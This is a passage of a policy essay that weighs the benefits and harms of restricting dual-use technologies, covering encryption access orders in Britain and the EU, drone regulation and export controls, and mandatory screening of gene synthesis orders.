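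Security researchers reply that nobody can build a way into encrypted messages that only the police can use. The disagreement is illustrated by a 2018 proposal from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. They suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's group chat. The encryption would stay as strong as before, but the chat would have one more participant. They also argued that not all criminals would switch services once they knew about such a scheme. The proposal appears well targeted, because the company would add the investigator only to the chats of particular suspects.

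In 2019 a group of companies and civil-liberties organisations, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, objected to the plan in an open letter. Messaging apps tell users when someone joins a conversation, and let them check that the keys belong to the people they expect. The plan would require the company to change the app so that it could hide a participant. Every user would then have to trust that the company would never misuse this power, and that hackers and other governments would never get hold of it. In the notation used earlier, the officials measured *b* by the number of chats investigators would enter, while their critics measured it by the number of people who could no longer trust the list of participants.

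Intruders have taken over official access systems before. In 2004 and 2005, someone used the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's Greek network to listen to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials discovered that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several US telephone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. A senior US cybersecurity official then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. Two cases are too few to estimate a yearly probability of theft, but they make it hard to believe that the chance is negligible, especially for a key that would open a billion people's messages.

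Police can instead hack particular devices or services. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, a company that sold expensive encrypted phones and had many customers in organised crime. By 2023, according to Europol, the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. It was much better targeted than any order to WhatsApp could be, since honest people had little reason to buy such a phone. But the police had to find a weakness first, and if they keep a flaw in ordinary phones secret so they can reuse it, everyone who owns one remains exposed. The EncroChat case also suggests that the most serious criminals will pay for their own services, so weakening popular apps would mainly expose less careful criminals.

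### Britain's order to Apple

The current British dispute is about Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that extends end-to-end encryption to most of the data customers keep in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Without it, Apple holds keys to customers' backups and photographs and can hand over their contents. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read such data. The order was a technical capability notice, which the Home Secretary can issue under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Apple withdrew the feature from the UK rather than comply, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

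American officials objected that the order could reach US citizens' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. Soon afterwards the *Financial Times* reported a second notice. Privacy International, one of the groups challenging the orders, describes this notice in *PI Apple TCN Challenge* as aimed at "British users". Narrowing the order this way would target it better, because British police mostly want British suspects' data and users elsewhere would keep their protection. But within Britain it would still treat suspects and everyone else alike.

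How much British users lose depends on the starting point. The government says the notice only requires Apple to maintain help it has given the police for years, and Apple did hold these keys for everyone until it introduced the feature in 2022. The benefit lost is therefore the extra safety the feature would have given customers who turned it on. Apple considers that loss serious because data breaches keep growing. The gain to the police may come mainly from people who never change their settings, since a criminal who wants encrypted backups can use another company's software.

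For nearly two years ministers refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected that position and stated publicly that the government had given Apple a notice. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. They found that confirming the notice would tell Britain's adversaries nothing they could not learn elsewhere.

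The ruling matters to the benefit-to-harm test because outsiders cannot weigh a restriction whose existence is secret. In 1996, 13 of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee had access to classified information, and they concluded that the public could debate encryption policy well without it. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security, made a similar distinction to Martin, between a notice that can take encryption away from millions of people and a live operation against a suspect.

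The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple's first claim ended when circumstances changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. That claim and one by Privacy International, the civil-liberties group Liberty and two individuals are due to go to a full hearing, which the parties hope will take place in the first half of 2027.

### The EU's plan to scan messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that would have let authorities order companies to search private messages, including encrypted ones. Software on the user's phone would have checked the content of encrypted messages before encrypting them, a method called client-side scanning. Opponents call the proposal "Chat Control". *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament rejected this part of the plan, as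 did the member states after years of negotiation.

Client-side scanning leaves the encryption intact and needs no spare key, so its supporters consider it compatible with privacy. The easiest version compares each picture with a list of known abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, argues that this matching works and protects privacy because the software reports only matches. Detecting new images or grooming (adults approaching children for sex) is harder because the software has to judge unfamiliar content.

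By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists from 34 countries had signed an open letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), against scanning everyone's messages. They write that even matching known images is less precise and secure than its developers first claimed, and cite research on PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used tool. They add that client-side scanning would undermine the protection encryption provides and invite abuse, since whoever controls the software on the phone can see what the encryption was supposed to hide.

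The objection about reliability is partly a base-rate problem. If a service carries 10 billion messages a day and its detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, reviewers receive a million innocent messages every day, some of them family photographs or intimate conversations. A far lower error rate would make this manageable, but it would not affect the objection about control, because an accurate scanner can search for whatever someone puts on its list.

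In November 2025 the Council, which represents member states' governments, adopted a position on the EU's Chat Control plan that dropped compulsory scanning, according to the Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position*. In June 2026 the journalist Meister published leaked papers from the talks in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the papers show that the Commission, Council and Parliament had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content.

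Temporary EU rules let companies scan unencrypted messages for child sexual abuse. The rules lapsed on 3 April 2026, despite a joint appeal from the IWF and other child-protection groups, *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026), and lawmakers restored them in July. The new version runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, at Parliament's insistence, according to the CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. The exclusion protects honest users, but it also lets offenders avoid scanning by using encrypted services.

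The remaining disagreement is about who should be searched. At least nine governments want to let companies search all their users for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, only among particular suspects, and only with a judge's approval. Its approach would raise the targetedness ratio by relying on evidence about the person, as with a search warrant, but it would miss offenders whom nobody suspects yet and whom companies' reports help the police to find.

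The exclusion of encrypted content may not last either. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on 2 December that Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, had proposed removing the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that companies could then scan messages on people's phones before encrypting them. Ireland hopes to reach a final agreement at the next negotiating session, due on 8 December 2026. Without an agreement, the temporary rules and their exclusion of encrypted messages stay in force until April 2028.

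## Drones: restricting places, operators and payloads instead of the machine

In most countries nearly anyone can buy a camera drone, but the law limits where and how high it may fly, who may fly it and what it may carry. Regulators have built these rules on a difference between drones and encryption. A drone over a runway is in the wrong place whoever is flying it, while someone who intercepts an encrypted message cannot tell whether it is harmful. Most of the benefit of civilian drones arises away from runways and prison yards, so these rules can in principle remove a large share of the harm (*a*) while giving up a small share of the benefit (*b*).

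### Uses and misuses

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, at first approved commercial drone flights one operator at a time. According to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), it approved more than 5,500 operators this way, for work such as property photography, farming and inspecting infrastructure. It also issued over 900 authorisations to public bodies for tasks including search and rescue. Since August 2016 most low-risk flights have needed no individual approval. *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) ranks drones with thermal cameras among the most effective tools for finding missing people, fighting fires and inspecting structures.

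People who misuse drones value them for the same reason as everyone else, as a cheap way to get a camera or a small load over a fence. The prison service in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, 43% more than the year before. The National Football League counted 2,845 drones in closed airspace around its games in the 2023 season, though most of the pilots were probably fans who wanted a picture. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Nashville whom it accused of planning to fly a bomb into an electricity substation. In September 2025 drones closed Copenhagen airport for nearly four hours, and Danish police blamed a "capable operator" whom they could not identify.

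The war in Ukraine has shown how much more harm drones can do. Soldiers there fit camera drones with a clip that releases a grenade, or strap explosives to racing drones and fly them into vehicles. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian market, suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through other countries. In the United States and Western Europe, attackers have killed hardly anyone with a civilian drone, so the argument for restriction there rests mostly on attacks that officials fear.

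### Rules for ordinary flights

American rules combine several restrictions, and most other countries have something similar.

| Rule | Main US requirement | What it helps to stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight class | Drones of 55 pounds (25 kg) or more need special approval | Heavy loads and the worst crashes | Small drones carrying drugs, a grenade or a camera |
| Registration | Owners register drones over 250 g, and any drone they fly for work | Careless flying, if someone recovers the drone | Owners who never register |
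| Pilot certificate | People who fly for work pass a test and a security check | Mistakes made through ignorance | Offenders who fly without one |
| No-fly zone | Pilots need permission near many airports and must avoid major sports events | Stray flights | Anyone willing to break the rule |
| Altitude limit | Usually 400 feet (about 120 m) | Most conflicts with passing aircraft | Smuggling, spying and attacks close to the ground |
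| Remote ID | The drone broadcasts its identity and position, and where its pilot is | Anonymous flying of ordinary drones | Home-built drones and disabled transmitters |

The European Union relies more on weight. People may fly a drone under 250 grams over bystanders, though not over crowds. They must normally keep a drone of up to 4 kg at least 30 metres from bystanders, and must fly heavier models well away from built-up areas. Weight is a good guide to how badly a falling drone would injure someone, so weight classes are well suited to limiting injuries from accidents. They do little to prevent misuse, since a very light drone can still film through a bedroom window.

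Every rule in the table restricts law-abiding people, but a no-fly zone also makes enforcement easier. An officer who sees a drone above a prison need not prove that it is carrying drugs, because the flight itself is an offence. This helps only if the police can find the pilot or bring down the drone. In January 2024 the British government created 400-metre no-fly zones around closed prisons in England and Wales, and the 43% rise in incidents came in the following financial year. Better reporting may explain some of the rise, but the zones did not deter the smugglers.

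American lawmakers have since turned to stopping individual drones. Congress's defence law for 2026 gave state and local police new powers against drones. In July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, waived its usual approval rules so that police and prisons could buy and use counter-drone devices on an authorised list (sUAS News, *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act*, 2026). Well-aimed devices have almost no effect on law-abiding pilots elsewhere, although a jammer can disrupt other radio signals nearby.

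### What Remote ID costs and what it gains

The FAA's Remote ID rule is meant to help authorities find a drone's pilot. Since September 2023, most drones in American airspace have had to broadcast an identifier, their position, altitude and speed, and the position of the control station. Owners of older drones can attach a transmitter, which broadcasts the take-off point instead of the control station's current position. Drones with neither built-in Remote ID nor a transmitter must be flown within the pilot's sight at designated sites, mostly model-aircraft fields.

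The FAA estimated that the rule would cost $230.7 million over ten years, discounted at 3% a year. Drone owners and operators would bear $181.3 million of this, manufacturers $33.8 million and the FAA itself $12.1 million. The net cost would be $227.1 million, or about $26.6 million a year. An earlier version would have made drones report over the internet to private service companies, at a net cost of $582 million. After about 53,000 public comments, the FAA dropped that requirement and required only a broadcast, which drones could make with an add-on transmitter costing about $50.

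The FAA put a figure on only one benefit, the time its inspectors would save on investigations, which it valued at $3.6 million over the ten years, less than 2% of the cost. It described the safety and security benefits only in words, saying that officers could locate a pilot, tell lawful flights from suspicious ones and educate careless flyers. It then concluded that the benefits justified the costs.

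Several commenters objected. A project at George Mason University's Mercatus Center pointed out that the FAA had not established how much risk an unidentified drone poses to aircraft away from airports. DJI, which had hired the consultancy NERA to evaluate the proposal, noted that some of the safety improvement might have happened without the rule. The FAA replied that officers can learn very little about a threat by looking at a drone, and compared Remote ID with radar data and car number plates. It explained how the rule could help but did not show how much it would help.

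The FAA's cost estimate also has gaps. One commenter asked about the cost of equipping 18,000 police departments and training 750,000 officers to use the signals. The FAA accepted that this would cost money but left it out because the rule does not require the police to do anything. It also conceded that it had probably underestimated the number of recreational drones. It did not put a dollar value on the loss of privacy, although members of the public can read the signals on a phone, according to the federal appeals court that upheld the rule (D.C. Circuit, 2022).

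The Remote ID rule pays for itself if it prevents more than $26.6 million of harm a year. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at roughly $11 million at the time, so preventing two or three deaths a year would be enough. That is plausible if Remote ID prevents a collision with an airliner once in several decades, but not if it mainly helps officers to warn hobbyists. The FAA also called Remote ID a step towards allowing flights over people and at night, which would increase the benefit of drones. It did not count those gains, and one commenter doubted that such flights needed Remote ID.

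The rule is weaker against deliberate misuse. The FAA agreed that it would not stop malicious people from building drones that broadcast nothing, but argued that a failure to broadcast would itself be a warning sign. That sign becomes less useful as more honest pilots also fail to broadcast. Suppose one flight in 10,000 is hostile and every hostile pilot switches off the transmitter. If 1% of honest flights also don't broadcast, police will find about 100 harmless non-broadcasting drones for each hostile one, and if 30% don't, they will find about 3,000. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* predicts low compliance among owners of older drones and advises the police not to rely on Remote ID alone.

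### Geofencing and DJI's retreat from it

A manufacturer can go further and program the drone not to enter certain places. DJI voluntarily began building no-fly zones into its drones in 2013, using satellite positioning to keep them away from places such as airports and prisons.

DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its flight app would warn American customers about restricted zones instead of blocking flights there, a change it had begun making in Europe a year earlier. The new zones follow the FAA's own maps, and a pilot can dismiss a warning and carry on. DJI gave several reasons for the change. Regulators hold the operator responsible and had never required geofencing. DJI's old zones followed an international airport standard that did not always match the FAA's data. And pilots with instant FAA approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to unlock the drone, which could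 delay emergency crews.

That last complaint is well founded. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a guide on a Colorado government site, gives fire and police agencies a model letter to send to DJI. In the test's terms, rescuers were false positives, and a delay is much more serious for them than for a hobbyist.

Critics answered that many pilots need the block. Digital Camera World's *DJI says dropping a drone safety feature in the US* reports one American pilot's worries, and The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) pointed to a drone that had just hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The collision, on 9 January, damaged the aircraft's wing and took it out of service during the fires. It happened four days before DJI removed the block, so the block had not prevented it. The pilot was reckless but did not mean to hit anything. Prosecutors later said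 that he had gone to look at the fire damage and lost sight of the drone.

Geofencing works best against accidents and carelessness, which DJI said it was meant to prevent. A smuggler can buy another brand or modify the software, so removing the flight blocks probably increased stray flights more than deliberate misuse. DJI said it had seen no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but it published no figures with that claim and had an interest in making it. Since no law required the blocks, the company could remove them without anyone publicly weighing the benefits against the harms.

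### Export controls by range and payload

Export controls come closer to restricting the machine itself, because they sort drones by what they can carry and how far. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which began in 1987 and has 35 member countries, was originally meant to limit the spread of systems for delivering nuclear weapons. Its members should normally refuse to export a drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. They decide case by case on drones with the same range but a smaller payload, and on autonomous drones that can spray more than 20 litres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a wider agreement on dual-use goods, covers drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for an hour, or for half an hour if they can also take off in strong gusts.

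The thresholds work for large military drones, which few companies make and hardly any civilians need, but they do not cover the racing drones used in Ukraine, which can destroy a tank with a kilogram or two of explosive at a range of some ten kilometres. They also restrict some harmless machines. The 20-litre limit was a sensible precaution against chemical attack when few people sprayed crops by drone, but ordinary farm models now carry 40 litres.

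Commercial rivalry also affects these rules. In July 2020 the US government decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour as if they belonged in the less strict category of the missile-control agreement. It argued that the old reading gave an advantage to sellers outside the agreement, which include China. The drones were as dangerous as before, but rival sellers now stood to profit if the US refused to export them.

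### The American restrictions on foreign drones

Since December 2025 the United States has restricted drones by where they come from. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) put all foreign-made drones and their critical components on the Covered List, the commission's register of equipment it considers a threat to national security. New models on the list cannot get the radio approval they need for sale in the United States. Shops could still sell models that already had approval, and owners could keep flying the drones they had. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the rule names no country but that most people understand it to target China. The FAA had estimated that foreign companies made 87.6% of the small drones sold in America.

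The security agencies behind the decision cited misuse, including drug smuggling by cartels, deliveries to prisons and threats to the 2026 World Cup, but a smuggler can use an American drone as easily as a Chinese one. The agencies' main argument concerns suppliers. A foreign government could order a manufacturer to hand over flight data or disable fleets through a software update, and American forces could run short of drones and parts in a war.

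The exemptions suggest that the restriction was meant more to secure the supply of drones than to prevent their misuse. Within weeks the FCC exempted drones on a Pentagon-approved list and those with enough American content, and in June 2026 it exempted toys. Other foreign makers can apply for individual approval. In July the FCC (2026) published a Pentagon ruling that such drones pose no unacceptable risk as long as the maker keeps to its plan to move production to the United States, subject to updated vetting. An official in charge of industrial policy signed the ruling. Moving a factory may secure supply, but it does not make the drones less useful to a cartel.

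Two more proposals from July would stop imports and sales of models that already have approval. One covers nine companies, including the farm-drone maker XAG, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). In the other, the FCC (2026) would treat a foreign drone as "military-grade" if it has any one of seven features, among them a take-off weight of 55 pounds or more, thermal imaging, laser mapping, the ability to spray pesticide, and the ability to fly in formation, even for light shows.

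The second proposal looks more like the benefit-to-harm test because it sorts drones by capability, but it restricts features that honest users badly want. Few households miss strong hydrogen peroxide, whereas rescuers buy thermal cameras for the same reason soldiers do. American-made drones with the same features would stay on sale. The objectors in TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* range from sheriffs to farmers. People who answer consultations are not a random sample, so the percentage is weak evidence of how large the loss would be, but the responses show who expects to bear it. On 1 December 2026 Timm still described the rules as proposals.

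The formula for the balance has no place for this motive. *H* is the harm that users do, and the restrictions on foreign drones mostly address harm that a supplier or its government might do. Someone could add a term *S* for the value of a secure supply:

net benefit = *aH* − *bB* − *C* + *S*

A restriction could then be worthwhile even if it prevented no misuse. The worry behind *S* has some basis. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the leading American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries to its customers. But counting prison deliveries doesn't help estimate *S*, which requires evidence on how likely a wider cut-off is, how quickly American factories could replace the imports, and what fire departments and farmers would pay in the meantime.

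## Gene synthesis: screening orders against rare but severe misuse

There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a weapon, so nobody can count its misuse the way a prison can count the drones that fly over its walls. People who want to restrict its sale mainly fear a deliberately caused pandemic. Gene synthesis therefore raises the question of whether a very large harm can justify a restriction before anyone has caused it.

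### How a laboratory orders DNA

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, whose order carries genetic information. A researcher who needs a particular gene can upload its sequence to a supplier's website, and the supplier makes the DNA and mails it. A typical gene costs $70 to $210, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests, gene therapies and crops.

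Scientists can also make viruses this way, because viral genomes are short. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 nucleotides, compared with 3 billion in the human genome. In 2002 scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA. It cost them $300,000, and IFP estimates that the same material would now cost less than $1,000.

A supplier that screens its orders checks both the sequence and the customer. Software first compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. Under the 2024 American rules, as Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) summarises them, the software examined each stretch of 200 nucleotides. A stretch was a "sequence of concern" if its closest match was to an organism or toxin on the government's control lists, unless an unregulated organism had exactly the same sequence. Without that exception, suppliers would flag a lot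 of ordinary work, since dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives.

When the software flags an order, staff look at the match and at who placed the order. They may check the customer's institution and publications, check whether the customer is under sanctions, and ask what the DNA is for. A match does not by itself prove bad intent, because a laboratory developing an Ebola vaccine has good reason to order Ebola genes. The supplier ships the order if the answers are satisfactory, and otherwise can refuse it and tell the authorities.

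### A harm nobody has observed

Nearly all orders are legitimate, so the ratio of misuses to uses is close to zero. The value ratio depends on the harm of an event that has not happened. The expected harm *H* is the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic multiplied by the damage it would do. COVID-19, which killed millions of people and cost the world economy trillions of dollars, gives some idea of the damage, but there is no comparable evidence about the chance.

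The lack of attacks so far rules out only high probabilities. If the chance had been 10% in every year since 2002, the chance of 24 years without an attack would be only 8%. At 1% a year it would be 79%, and at 1 in 1,000 it would be 98%. The record therefore fits a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 100,000 about equally well, although *H* is a thousand times larger in the first case. The past may also be a poor guide, since synthesis is now much cheaper and AI may help more people do difficult laboratory work.

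A regulator can still reach a decision if the restriction is cheap. Suppose that commercial gene synthesis is worth £10 billion a year to a country and that a man-made pandemic would cost it £1 trillion. Suppose also that screening orders would halve the chance of such a pandemic and cost £60 million a year, including the research lost to delays. A ban on commercial synthesis would reduce the chance by only 80%, because some people could still obtain a pathogen in other ways, and it would eliminate the £10 billion a year.

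| Yearly chance of a man-made pandemic without restriction | Net benefit of screening | Net benefit of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | −£55 million | −£9.99 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | −£10 million | −£9.92 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | £440 million | −£9.2 billion |
| 1 in 100 | £4.94 billion | −£2 billion |

Screening breaks even if the yearly chance of severe misuse is about 1 in 8,300, and a ban breaks even at 1 in 80. Anyone who thinks the chance lies between those two figures should favour screening and oppose a ban. The range is wide enough to include people who disagree a great deal about the danger. Counting the vaccines that depend on synthetic DNA would count further against the ban, since slower vaccine development would make natural pandemics deadlier.

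The obvious objection to this argument is that someone can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. The same problem affects every calculation in which a rare extreme event dominates the average. Putting a cost on the restriction reduces the problem because it shows how likely the disaster would have to be to justify the restriction. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 100,000 should reject even screening on these figures, and can do so while agreeing that a pandemic would be terrible.

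Measures taken after misuse are also a weak substitute for screening. An infection can spread widely before anyone identifies its source, and punishing the person responsible does not stop it. IFP notes that the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate supplies. Gene synthesis therefore meets both of Anderljung and Hazell's conditions, large potential harm and inadequate alternatives.

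### What screening costs

Comparing sequences costs very little, since free software can check thousands of nucleotides a second, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. On an order of $70 to $210, the human check would add between 7% and 20% to the price, and the AI-assisted one less than 2%. Returning customers may not need a full check every time, so the average cost per order should be lower.

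Published data on false positives are much scarcer. IFP says that one free tool, SecureDNA, checks even very short fragments with few false positives, but it gives no rate. The rate matters less than it would if the software blocked customers outright, because most people whose orders are wrongly flagged only have to answer a question and wait. Zakaria, Franchi and colleagues (2026), in *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union*, assume that resolving a flagged order costs €100, though they note that some companies report customer checks for about $20. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of orders, the checks would add an average of €1 to each order. If one order in a million came from someone planning harm, staff would have to examine about 10,000 innocent orders for each malicious one, at a cost of €1 million. That precision would be far too low to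 justify an arrest, but it is more acceptable for a customer check.

Two studies have estimated both the benefits and the costs of mandatory screening. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated in December 2025 that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent and a net benefit of £150 million a year. These figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year, the amount used in the example above. For the EU, Zakaria and colleagues estimate €6 of benefit for every €1 and a net benefit of €4.6 billion a year, which implies a cost of about €920 million. The costs they count include legitimate research that people would delay, abandon or move abroad.

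Both results depend on assumptions about how likely a disaster is. If costs stayed the same, the British policy would break even with 29% of the assumed benefit and the EU one with 17%, so the costs of both would exceed their benefits if the true benefit were a tenth of the estimate. The EU benefits also include fewer accidental releases, which would not count in the misuse test.

The two studies are not fully independent either. Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, credits Richard Bruns with co-writing the British study's annexes, and Bruns also worked on the EU study. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, commissioned the EU study. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

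### How much misuse screening could prevent

Researchers can measure how many suppliers screen orders and how often their software catches a dangerous sequence, but not the share of harm that screening removes, because nobody has observed an attack using synthesized DNA.

About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, with 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, agree to screen their orders, and by a common estimate they hold about 80% of the market. But that is their share of sales, and someone refused by one company can try another, however small. IFP would like more than 80% of companies to check both orders and customers by 2030.

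The target comes partly from a model of someone who keeps trying different suppliers. In that model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit starts to grow quickly at 50% to 60%. IFP attributes much of the gain to deterrence, because a would-be attacker cannot tell which company will report the order. It compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried one. The comparison is imperfect because car thieves usually steal many cars, so a small risk on each theft adds up, whereas an attacker might need to succeed only once. The model's poor results at low coverage are therefore probably a better guide for DNA than LoJack is.

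IFP reports that a 2025 test found many suppliers shipping potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other researchers disputed its methods, but unpublished tests involving industry and governments led to the same general conclusion. Some companies that said they screened orders did not do it well enough. The testers have sensibly kept the details private to avoid helping anyone exploit them, but this prevents outsiders from checking the results.

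In the best-known test of the software, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins on a computer. They then tested whether four screening systems would still recognise the altered sequences, and thousands got through.

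The researchers told the companies about the problem and helped them update the software before publishing. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The improvement is hard to quantify because Microsoft's summary of the paper gives the earlier misses only as "thousands", and the later rate covers only the most dangerous variants, not all 75,000.

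A sequence that screening misses may not produce a working toxin. The proteins in the study existed only as predictions, and IFP reports that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function in laboratory tests. But every sequence in the study was based on a protein already known to be dangerous. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought predicting the danger of entirely new proteins would be a significant challenge.

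For now, the share of companies that screen limits the benefit more than the quality of their software does. If half of companies screened and their software caught 97% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to one company at random would have about a 49% chance of being stopped. Perfect software would raise this to 50%, while getting 80% of companies to screen with the existing software would raise it to 78%.

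### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

American policy began in 2010, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published voluntary guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA. According to the Federal Register (2023), the government revised it in 2023 because scientists could by then convert RNA into DNA and back easily, laboratories were buying machines to make their own DNA, and harmful sequences could come from organisms that were not on any list. The new version covered all of these, but HHS (2023) still presented its standards as recommendations.

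In April 2024, a White House framework made the advice a condition of federal funding for life-sciences research. Recipients had to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that screened, though suppliers only had to attest that they did. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the future of screening after that order as uncertain.

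The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security nonprofit, explains its main provisions. Recipients of federal life-sciences money must buy only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

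Verification by NIST addresses a weakness of the 2024 framework, its reliance on suppliers' own claims. But CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers. Laboratories need the list to comply, although IFP had warned that naming the suppliers that screen would weaken deterrence by revealing which ones might not.

The policy leaves out companies, individuals and laboratories that take no federal money. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to their orders. The House bill dates from 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress starts in January 2027 will have to start over. NTI hopes for a single combined bill early in that Congress.

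The UK has also relied on voluntary guidance, issued in October 2024. According to IFP, its government has made mandatory screening a priority. In February 2026, the government told Parliament that it had invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to present its cost-benefit study (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). The European Commission has included compulsory screening in its proposed Biotech Act, which is otherwise largely deregulatory.

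| Measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| US guidance of 2010 and 2023 | Nobody |
| US framework of 2024 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funds, until the government replaced it |
| US policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funds, in stages until October 2027 |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Nobody unless Congress passes them |
| UK guidance of 2024 | Nobody |
| EU Biotech Act | Nobody yet; as proposed, suppliers and professional users throughout the EU |

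Zakaria and colleagues compared these kinds of policy for the EU. They estimated a net benefit of €193 million a year for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for a condition on research funding like the American one, and €4.6 billion for a law that covers everyone. The benefit rises so steeply because, as in IFP's model, a refused customer can try a provider that the policy doesn't cover.

### Objections to mandatory screening

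Small suppliers worry about the burden of screening, because manual customer checks take staff time and the cost of setting up a system weighs more on a company with few orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks, in which large suppliers might use their influence to shape rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) argues that free screening tools have greatly reduced the cost, and that a uniform standard would stop companies that skip the checks from undercutting those that make them.

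This may explain why many of the companies facing the rules want them. Executives from American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI supported a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Large manufacturers' support does not settle the worry about capture, since they would be the most likely to benefit from it. Free tools and a single credential that customers could use with every supplier would help small firms more.

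Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, are harder to screen because no outside supplier sees each order. The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover machines already in laboratories (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them. IFP says that few benchtop synthesisers are in use so far, which is an argument for building in the controls now, before laboratories own thousands of them.

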